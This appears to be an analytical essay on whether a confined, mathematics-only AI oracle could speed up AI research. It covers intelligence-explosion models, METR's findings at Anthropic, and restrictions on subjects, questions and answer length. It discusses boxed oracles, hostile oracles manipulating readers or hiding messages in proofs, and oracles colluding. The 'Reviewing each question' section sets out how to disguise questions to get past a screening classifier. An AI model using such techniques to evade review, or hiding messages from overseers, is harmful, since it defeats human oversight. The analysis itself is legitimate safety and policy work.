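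Those agents are improving quickly. 虎嗅网 reports that at OpenAI they could complete 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours by themselves in March, and 46% in October. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements to training text look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error. Such an agent could try a hundred filters on real web pages, train a small model on each result and keep the best, whereas an oracle could only prove theorems about filters in general.

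Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that AI research demands much less pure intelligence than proving the Riemann hypothesis did, so models are already clever enough to automate it. He thinks that in most fields they still lack practical knowledge, working pipelines and experiments. If he is right, a mathematics-only oracle would add to the intelligence AI companies already have but supply little of what they lack.

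Abstract subjects are therefore probably not the most direct route to better AI. In an ordinary year, better text, new reinforcement learning environments and many small tested changes should contribute more, and agents that write code and run experiments can help with all of these. The exception would be another change as large as the transformer, which outweighed everything else that Gundlach's team measured over eleven years. An oracle might find one without seeing any training text, but the developer would then have to train fairly large models to pick it out from the oracle's other suggestions.

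## Whether abstract answers could start a self-reinforcing loop

Even a small improvement could have large consequences if the better model it produced then found the next improvement. With a mathematics-only oracle, one cycle of this loop would go as follows.

1. The oracle answers a question, and the answer contains a way to train models more efficiently.
2. Engineers turn the answer into code and test it on small models.
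3. The developer trains the next oracle with the new method. With the same training compute as before, it comes out stronger.
4. The stronger oracle answers questions that its predecessor couldn't, and some of those answers improve training again.

The oracle does only the first and last steps. The other steps still need people, chips and weeks or months of training. A stronger model probably gives better mathematical answers, since OpenAI's models began to solve famous open problems as their pretraining loss fell. There is much less evidence that better mathematical answers improve training.

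### How long each doubling takes

The usual model of such a loop assumes that AI does all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, examines what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Good ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up.

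The returns parameter, *r*, captures this difference. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If *A* is efficiency and *R* is all the research to date, *A* grows as *R*^*r*. Doubling *A* means multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the chips now run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes

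2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, this is about 0.89, and with *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Tenth doubling | 435 days | 30 days | 11 days |
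| All ten doublings | 4.4 years | 300 days | 188 days |

With *r* = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 275 days. That can't happen, because *r* must fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a fixed amount of hardware allows. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. A loop that fades can still be fast at first. With *r* = 0.7, efficiency improves 32-fold in the first ten months.

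### Estimates of *r*

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so people estimate *r* from human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For algorithms in general, Davidson and Eth use a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with a lot of data. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". Their other figures come from Epoch AI, which usually measured research input by the number of researchers in a field.

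| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |

Davidson and Eth consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but *r* for that field could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Logical formulas and linear programming are the fields closest to an oracle's own work. But a high *r* in those fields doesn't help the loop much, because a faster program for solving logical formulas doesn't make the next oracle stronger.

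These figures leave out gains from prompting, fine-tuning and new capabilities. When Davidson and Eth included them, their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because fixed hardware would limit the number of experiments. The threshold of 1 lies well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or fade.

Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a probability of about 60% that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and finds only suggestive evidence that the returns are high enough.

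### Returns when compute is fixed

Scale-dependent improvements are a particular reason to lower *r*. Their gains grow with training compute, so if developers have been buying more chips, part of the measured growth in efficiency comes from the added compute. A loop running on fixed hardware wouldn't get that part.

The transformer shows how large the error can be. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. If that gap then widened by 63% a year as compute budgets grew, the transformer would have been roughly 1,400 times as efficient by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of that gain would have come from larger budgets. If an estimate of *r* = 1.4 rested entirely on this comparison, the corrected value would be about 0.84, and the loop would fade rather than accelerate.

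Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress over much shorter periods. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then measure how much compute the 2025 methods need to match it. In the example they need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5.

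That is a much smaller correction than the one for the transformer, because compute only tripled between the two measurements. It could still matter if *r* is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is 76% of a gain of 3.3, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, while an estimate of 3 would fall to 2.3, still far above the threshold. These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the correction works, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real ones.

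### A loop with one automated part

A mathematics-only oracle would automate only part of the research. Let *φ* be the share of research time that goes into abstract reasoning of the kind the oracle can do. If its answers arrive instantly, then by Amdahl's law research becomes at most

1 / (1 − *φ*)

times as fast. With *φ* = 0.3, the limit is 1.43. It is 2 with *φ* = 0.5 and 10 with *φ* = 0.9.

A better oracle doesn't raise this limit, which is a more serious problem for the loop than the size of the speed-up. In Davidson and Eth's model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI systems doing research, but an oracle that already answers instantly can't save its users any more time. If the rest of the research effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the one before, which is 1.78 times with *r* = 1.2 and still 1.19 times with *r* = 4.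 The oracle therefore speeds up research once, and diminishing returns then gradually slow it down again, whatever the value of *r*.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of better technology: more AI research per chip, and a smaller share of research tasks that only humans can do. In its model, the tasks complement one another, so extra work on one can't fully make up for too little work on another. A mathematics-only oracle can become much more efficient, but its restriction to mathematics stops it from taking over the programming or the experiments.

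This calculation counts only time. A stronger oracle might also have better ideas, and one idea as good as the transformer would be worth more than years of faster routine work. Such ideas could produce a large jump in AI progress, perhaps several, but a steady loop would need them to keep coming faster than they became harder to find.

The value of *φ* can also change. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours, of which 30 are abstract reasoning, 50 are programming and 20 are everything else. An oracle can make it at most 1.43 times as fast. If coding agents then cut the programming from 50 hours to 5, the project takes 55 hours, and abstract reasoning is 55% of the total. The same oracle could now make the project up to 2.2 times as fast. A company with good coding agents therefore gets a larger speedup from an oracle than one without them.

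### What METR found at Anthropic

There is no good published measurement of *φ*, and the 0.3 above is only an example. The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's models' capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most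 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The acceleration in research work itself may be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

- Capability also depends on training compute, which AI assistance doesn't increase. If capability is improving twice as fast, training methods must be improving about two to three times as fast.
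- Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows as the square root of the work, so the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, although Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

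An oracle could produce a tenfold speed-up by itself only if abstract reasoning took up at least 90% of researchers' time, which is hard to believe when so much of the work is programming. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Anthropic's agents can read, change and run the company's code, so Kwa's finding is good evidence that unrestricted AI speeds up research but poor evidence that an oracle would.

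METR's results also concern tasks with clear goals. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. But Davidson and Eth's model requires a system that can do all of the research, and a system can greatly accelerate research without coming close to that.

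### Chips for experiments

In a simple feedback model, all progress comes from cognitive work, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that large experiments probably matter too.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that includes both. The rate of software progress is proportional to

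labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI systems. If an oracle makes labour 1.43 times as productive and compute stays the same, software progress becomes only 1.22 times as fast. Doubling the rate through labour alone takes a 3.5-fold increase.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong reason to give them more chips. If both inputs doubled, software progress would also double, and labour would account for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the credit. The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, which the public evidence can't confirm. If it did, some of the apparent self-improvement by AI is due to the company spending more on chips.

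*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to describe how well labour and compute can replace each other. When *σ* is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a lack of compute, but when it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops progress from getting any faster. The table shows how much research effort grows when compute is fixed, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

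| Increase in labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43-fold | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

The value of *σ* matters a great deal for a company that automates all its research. With *σ* = 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, while with *σ* = 2 there would be no limit. For an oracle that makes labour 1.43 times as productive, *σ* hardly matters, because the gain is about 20% in every case.

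Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the case for a loop at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. Also, a company that keeps adding chips may never reach the bottleneck that would stop a loop on fixed hardware.

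Better methods can partly make up for a lack of chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a small test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Davidson and Eth add that small tests sometimes predict large runs well. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Small tests are bad at predicting the effect of improvements whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer.

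### When the loop would close

Even a mathematics-only oracle can speed up later research by reducing the compute that experiments need. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency increases research effort by *s*%. Research effort then grows by a factor of 2^*s* with each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *s*) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if *r* × *s* is greater than 1. With Greenblatt's formula and a fixed number of chips, this gives the following thresholds.

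| What increases as efficiency improves | *s* | *r* needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Neither labour nor the number of experiments | 0 | none is high enough |
| The number of experiments | 0.45 | above 2.2 |
| Labour | 0.55 | above 1.8 |
| Both | 1 | above 1 |

An oracle whose users do everything else by hand belongs in the second row at best. Davidson and Eth's estimate of 1 to 4 allows an *r* above 2.2, but their estimate of 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware doesn't. They didn't make either estimate for this formula, so the comparison is rough. If useful experiments must be as large as the hardware allows, better efficiency won't let users run more of them, and the oracle belongs in the first row.

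The loop could close if other AI systems did the programming and testing, because labour would then also grow with efficiency. Most of that loop would exist without the oracle, and the oracle would matter mainly if the other systems lacked abstract ideas. The loop could also close if the oracle produced a theory accurate enough to replace most experiments, because research would then need far fewer chips and *φ* would be close to 1.

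In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others, and derive a condition for growth to keep accelerating. Mathematics is a weak starting point for such acceleration if few of its results improve AI training, because an oracle could then double its output of theorems every month without improving its successor.

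Training time slows the loop further. Davidson and Eth expect it to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In their example, a 30-fold gain lets the developer cut a two-month run to 20 days and leaves a tenfold gain for a stronger model. The gains from better optimizers have been much smaller. A 1.4-fold gain could cut a 60-day run to 43 days, but the next oracle would then be no stronger than the last. If the developer used the gain to train a stronger oracle instead, the run would still take 60 days.

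## Restricting the subject, the question or the answer

Even if a mathematics-only oracle never starts a loop, its answers can still give developers ordinary gains, such as a better optimizer or a way to store numbers in less memory. Preventing this would require a narrower rule. It could forbid the branches of mathematics closest to AI, require review of every question, or limit what the oracle may send back.

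### Forbidding some subjects

A subject ban would rule out questions in optimization, learning theory, numerical linear algebra (the study of how to compute with matrices) and algorithms, and allow everything else. It would block the most direct requests, such as asking for the best polynomials for Muon or a faster way to compute attention. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because mathematicians already sort their papers by subject.

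A paper's subject is a poor guide to its usefulness for AI. The classification that mathematics journals use puts tensor rank under algebraic geometry, so a ban on AI-related subjects would still let an oracle study tensor rank to find better ways to multiply matrices. Results also find uses in other fields, often decades after their discovery.

In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss were studying when one can extend a function from part of a space to the whole of it without making it much steeper. They needed a lemma about squeezing points into fewer dimensions. A later version of it shows that *N* points always fit into about

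4 ln *N* / (*ε*²/2 − *ε*³/3)

dimensions with every squared distance correct to within a share *ε*. For a million points and an *ε* of 0.2, that is about 3,200 dimensions, however many the points had originally. The usual way to do this is a random projection, which multiplies each point by a matrix of random numbers. TurboQuant used the same idea in 2025 to compress the key-value cache. Its second step multiplies the remaining error by a random matrix and stores only the sign of each result.

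Geometers have known about E8, an especially tight arrangement of points in eight dimensions, since the nineteenth century. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that it gives the densest packing of equal spheres in that space. Albert Tseng and colleagues used it in 2024 for QuIP#, a method that stores a language model's weights in about 2 bits each. QuIP# treats each group of eight weights as a point in eight dimensions and replaces it with one of 65,536 points based on E8, so each group takes 16 bits to record.

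A third case started in 1964, when Richard Sinkhorn showed in a statistics journal that if you take a square table of positive numbers and repeatedly rescale its rows and then its columns to add up to 1, it settles into a table where both do. In December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this procedure to a small matrix that mixes several parallel streams of information at each layer of a transformer. A matrix of positive numbers whose rows and columns all add up to 1 can't lengthen the streams, whereas one that lengthened them by 5% at each layer would lengthen them almost 19-fold over 60 layers.

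Nobody screening questions in 1964 or 1984 would have had a reason to block these. The long gaps partly support a ban, since a twenty-year delay might satisfy its supporters. But the gaps arose partly because people in one field didn't know what people in another had proved, and AI systems know the literature of both.

Ideas already cross between fields much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Related techniques solved other important problems within days. By August OpenAI had listed two follow-up papers in theoretical computer science. One proved that finding the two points farthest apart in a large set takes a long time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH was disproved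 in October, so the paper no longer shows that the problem takes a long time.

In a similar surprise from the October release, OpenAI's model used the same trick from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods) on two problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognizes the trick as a favourite of his, says in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the problems "could not be farther apart". None of these recent cases extends to AI training, but they make it hard to trust a boundary between subjects.

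The ban would also rule out a lot of useful mathematics. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by importance, has 57 problems in theoretical computer science, 26 in cryptography, coding, information and optimization, and 8 in applied and computational mathematics. If the ban covered all of these, it would remove 91 problems, or 18% of the list. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 91 have little to do with the banned subjects. But 18% probably understates the practical value lost, because the largest group on the list is number theory and arithmetic geometry, with 117 problems, and few of their solutions would help an engineer.

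Airlines use optimization to schedule crews, and hospitals use it to match kidney donors with patients. Weather forecasts and crash simulations depend on numerical linear algebra. In the mid-2000s, Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others showed that solving an optimization problem can recover an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. In 2017, US regulators approved MRI scanners that use the method. The ban would cover future theorems of this kind. It would also cover learning theory, which AI safety researchers badly want because it might one day explain when a trained model will behave differently in new situations.

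### Reviewing each question

The oracle's owner could have a person or a classifier read each question and reject any that looked useful for AI development, instead of banning whole subjects. This would allow most questions about optimization but block a request for a better way to train language models.

The main weakness is that one can ask the same mathematical question in many forms. A scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications is a way to write a certain 16-by-16-by-16 array as a sum of 48 simple arrays, so the question need not mention matrices. A good reviewer might still recognize the array, which has 64 ones and is otherwise all zeros. However, the asker can disguise it:

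1. Choose three random invertible 16-by-16 matrices, and use one to mix the entries along each of the array's three directions. Nearly all 4,096 entries are now different from zero, but the smallest number of simple arrays that add up to it is the same as before.
2. Ask the oracle to write the new array as a sum of 48 simple arrays.
3. Apply the inverse matrices to each of the 48 pieces. The result is a scheme for the original array.

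A reviewer could test for this trick, because mixing preserves an array's symmetries and the matrix multiplication array has unusually many. But the reviewer would need a similar test for every other object an AI developer might want to hide.

The disguise also makes the answer less useful to an engineer who wants a scheme whose weights are only 0, 1 and −1. There is no natural way to ask for such weights once the array is scrambled, so the unscrambled scheme would probably have awkward ones, and the engineer would have to look for a neater version.

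A reduction translates one problem into another, and can hide a question even in a different field. In a circuit of NAND gates, a gate with inputs *a* and *b* has the output *c* = 1 − *ab*. The equation *x*² = *x* forces *x* to be 0 or 1. The question of whether a network with 1,000 weights can fit some data therefore becomes an algebraic one of whether a list of quadratic equations has a common solution.

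Questions about programs can also be rewritten as questions about whole numbers. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* shows how to express the claim that a program eventually stops as the claim that there is a number *N* such that the program stops after *N* steps. The program could try out training recipes and stop only if it finds one that reaches a target loss. No reviewer can reliably spot questions rewritten this way, because no general method can determine whether two mathematical statements are equivalent.

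A reviewer could still catch many questions meant to help AI development, and the most practical ones are often the easiest to detect. With 10,000 examples, the 1,000-weight question turns into about 500 million equations with no visible pattern, which no algebraist would ask about. Extracting a long answer bit by bit takes thousands of nearly identical questions. A reviewer could also recognize requests for what engineers need, such as a limit on rounding errors in 8-bit arithmetic or a fast memory exactly the size of an H100's.

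But some valuable questions are short and look completely natural. For example, the polynomial problem behind Polar Express would look like ordinary approximation theory, a subject that dates from the nineteenth century.

Even a good classifier would reject many harmless questions. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 questions are meant to help AI development, and that the classifier rejects 95% of those and 2% of the others. It would stop 95 dangerous questions and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless questions for each dangerous one. A false rejection is a nuisance for a mathematician who can appeal to a human reviewer. The five dangerous questions that get through are a more serious problem, because anyone who receives a useful theorem can copy it.

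Refusals can help developers too. The reviewer has to know a lot about AI training to recognize which mathematics is useful for it, and each decision reveals some of that knowledge. An engineer who asks about ten obscure families of polynomials and gets one refusal learns which family to study. The owner could reduce this leak by refusing some harmless questions at random, but that would make the oracle even less useful to everyone else.

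### The provability oracle

A third approach lets people ask anything but restricts the answers. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an extreme version in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on Arbital. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms from which one can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that a hostile one could still do harm, and that an AI with fewer abilities is also less useful for protecting the world from other AIs. Alice then puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about people. Bob objects that it might learn about people from its own code and manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits, fixes when they arrive, and suggests using them to choose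 between two policies for dealing with AI. Bob replies that a hostile machine could use even that choice to steer the future.

In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it in ZF. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but adds that it is now useless.

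Alice disagrees and points out that they could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says that the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks his own would gain only a week or a month. He works on the mathematics of AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where, he says, "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Researchers there rarely know exactly which theorem they want.

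Alice finally asks whether the machine could suggest theorems as well. Bob finds this much more worrying, because an AI that chooses which theorems to present can influence how people design future AIs. Yudkowsky concludes that restrictions strong enough to make an AI much safer often leave it without an obvious use.

The verifier's 0 is also ambiguous, because the AI may have failed to find a proof, it may have hidden one, or there may be no proof to find. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes an example of the last case. He and Adam Yedidia built a simple computing machine with 7,918 states that runs forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent. The usual axioms of set theory can't prove that it runs forever, so even a perfect and honest oracle would get a 0.

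### Whether the 2026 results support Alice or Bob

Alice's example came true on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, and consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no human has read it all, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has remarked that we don't even know why the theorem is true.

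So far, mathematicians have learned little more than they would have from Alice's verifier. The one large difference is that the proof exists and people can study it.

The practical effects so far fit Bob's view. *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026) concludes that the proof changes "nothing at all" for cryptography. In October OpenAI had proved a weaker result, which rules out a quarter of the region where the zeros that the hypothesis is about might have been. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) rates that result's practical value as "none". The result guarantees that some algorithms work without random choices, but the random versions were already fast.

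Alice was right that mathematics would advance. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release and published results on 372, including 90 of ProofAtlas' top 500. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average. Nobody can say whether this amounts to two hundred years of human work, but Bob never denied that some fields would advance quickly.

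Bob's claim about thinking up theorems is harder to test, because nearly all of this progress was on problems that people had already stated. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* lists many such problems for anyone to try, but only 1,939 of them, about 3%, were already in Lean, the form that its proof checker needs. Translation into Lean is becoming easier, since OpenAI's model wrote the Lean versions of its own August proofs, but choosing a question worth asking is a different skill.

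OpenAI's result on the zeros may be weak evidence that AI systems are acquiring it. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Picking a target that is both valuable and within reach is a large part of the work Bob describes. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so for most of them outsiders can't tell how much of the choice of target was the model's.

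Bob was asking whether the box could make the world safer. If the worry is that it would speed up AI, a useless box is good news, but AI developers may find it more useful than Bob does. They have many problems they can state precisely, such as finding the weights that fit some data or the fewest multiplications for a given matrix size, while researchers like Bob have few. An oracle that only judges finished statements could therefore help the people building powerful AI more than the people trying to make it safe.

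### How much a short answer can carry

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "low-bandwidth oracle" that can choose only from a list of permitted answers. The list could be just yes and no, or every message shorter than the shortest one that might do harm. The paper warns against splitting a long answer between oracles. If 5-bit messages are safe and someone wants to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits, two oracles could each supply half. But they might cooperate to produce a dangerous combination of two safe halves.

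Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about an oracle that picks its words to manipulate people. But an honest oracle can speed up AI development just by giving true and helpful answers. How much it can help depends on how many bits a useful answer takes, and some very useful answers are short.

| Answer | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Which of two training methods has the better exponent | 1 bit |
| Which of 32 designs has the best exponent | 5 bits |
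| Jordan's three coefficients for Muon | 50 bits |
| Strassen's seven products for 2-by-2 matrices | 134 bits |
| A training program of 100 kilobytes | 800,000 bits |
| The weights of a model with 10¹¹ parameters | 1.6 trillion bits |

Limiting answers to 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, would block the program and the weights but allow everything above them in the table. It would also block almost every proof a mathematician might want to read. A length limit therefore removes more of the value of pure mathematics than of the small formulas engineers can use.

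Limiting each answer to one bit does little by itself, because a series of yes-or-no questions can recover any longer answer one bit at a time. The limit starts to matter when each bit is expensive. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average October result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the owner wiped the oracle after every answer, so that it had to start again each time, 50 bits at that price would cost $5,000 to $50,000, which is very little for an AI company.

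Extracting the 100-kilobyte program would cost between $80 million and $800 million. At $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of 176,000 chip-days costs about $8.4 million, so a program that halved the cost of one such run would not be worth extracting. It might be worth extracting if it halved the cost of a hundred such runs. If the oracle could keep its work, it would need to find the program only once, and each further bit would cost almost nothing. Alice's design would therefore limit AI development more effectively if the thermite also destroyed the oracle's notes.

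### Full proofs and suggested theorems

If the oracle may return whole proofs, every constructive proof will include a method. Experts can also build on a proof that doesn't include one. OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4 gave no method, but Pass used it to develop an algorithm, which a bare "yes" would not have allowed.

Requiring a proof that a computer can check makes answers more reliable but delays many of them. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof at first, so this rule would have delayed the other 58%. This would have had some benefit, because OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days.

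A checked proof may still be unsafe to read if the oracle is hostile, because a valid proof can contain a hidden message, as *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out. Asking for the shortest proof, with ties broken alphabetically, removes the oracle's freedom to choose between proofs. This does nothing to stop the oracle from speeding up AI development, and *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* rates improving AI capability as "probably possible" with an oracle that has no choice about its answers.

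An oracle that could suggest its own theorems would be the most useful and the most likely to speed up AI development. It might precisely state the questions that AI companies can't yet put into mathematics and supply the definitions needed to answer them. Developers would no longer need to know what to ask, though they would still have to test the resulting theory on real models.

Mathematicians would also miss this version most. *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to restricted oracles, says that making an oracle safe means giving up the freedom to ask anything and to clarify terms in a long discussion. Mathematicians often discover what they want to prove in that kind of discussion.

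The table compares each restriction with an oracle that may discuss any mathematics freely. The ratings are rough judgments and concern only the risk of speeding up AI, not the risk of manipulation.

| Restriction | What could still help AI developers | Risk of acceleration | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on optimization, learning theory, numerical linear algebra and algorithms | Results from permitted fields, such as random projections | Medium | Most of pure mathematics, much less of applied |
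| Review of each question | Short questions that look like ordinary mathematics | Medium | Most, apart from false rejections |
| One bit per question, with few questions | Hints about which idea to pursue | Low | Very little |
| One bit per question, with no limit on questions | Any explicit answer, bit by bit | High if the oracle keeps its work, otherwise medium | Moderate, but slow and expensive to get |
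| Answers of up to 1,000 bits, with few questions | Coefficients and small schemes | Medium | Little, since almost no proofs fit |
| Full, computer-checked proofs of statements that people choose | Methods inside the proofs | Medium to high | High |
| Theorems that the oracle suggests | New theories of training, as well as methods | Highest | Highest |

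## Who would use the answers, and what withholding them would change

Restricting an oracle slows AI development only if developers can't get the same answers elsewhere. They can already ask ordinary models research-level questions, often for a few hundred dollars a problem. According to the counterfactual objection, a confined oracle therefore adds only the answers those models wouldn't soon find, so a rule about its answers matters less than it seems to.

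### What ordinary models can already answer

The objection is largely right for moderately hard problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a proof checker, solved nine of the 353 open problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that it attempted. It also improved a known bound in convex optimization, for a few hundred dollars per problem, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. A company that wanted such a bound would lose little if an oracle's owner refused to supply it.

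The objection weakens as the problems get harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked for their apparent difficulty and interest. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. In the paper's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%) and four other models solved none. Yet by October 29 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The average result in that release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so the unreleased model behind it probably did better more because it was stronger than because it had a bigger budget.

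OpenAI didn't get its theorem on the zeros of the zeta function from its standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that the theorem needed far more than the usual three hours of thinking.

A lead over the public doesn't guarantee a lead over other AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. One of them may have held its proof back until the other published, but if so, withholding it didn't stop the other company from finding a proof. An owner who withholds an oracle's answer can delay its use only until a rival finds the same answer with its own internal model.

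The objection also assumes that somebody asks the question. Anyone could have looked for the best polynomials for Muon in 2024, but Amsel and colleagues published them only in 2025. The objection would apply less often to an oracle that suggests its own questions than to one that waits to be asked.

Hardly anyone would bother to confine a model no stronger than those already on sale, so the objection tends to fail in the very cases where people would want a mathematics-only oracle. Even in those cases, withholding an answer has a limited effect. The training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year, so an efficiency gain of a factor of *g* is equivalent to ln *g* / ln 5 years of that growth.

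| Efficiency gain | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|
| 1.01, like AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini | 2 days |
| 1.4, a good result for a new optimizer | 2.5 months |
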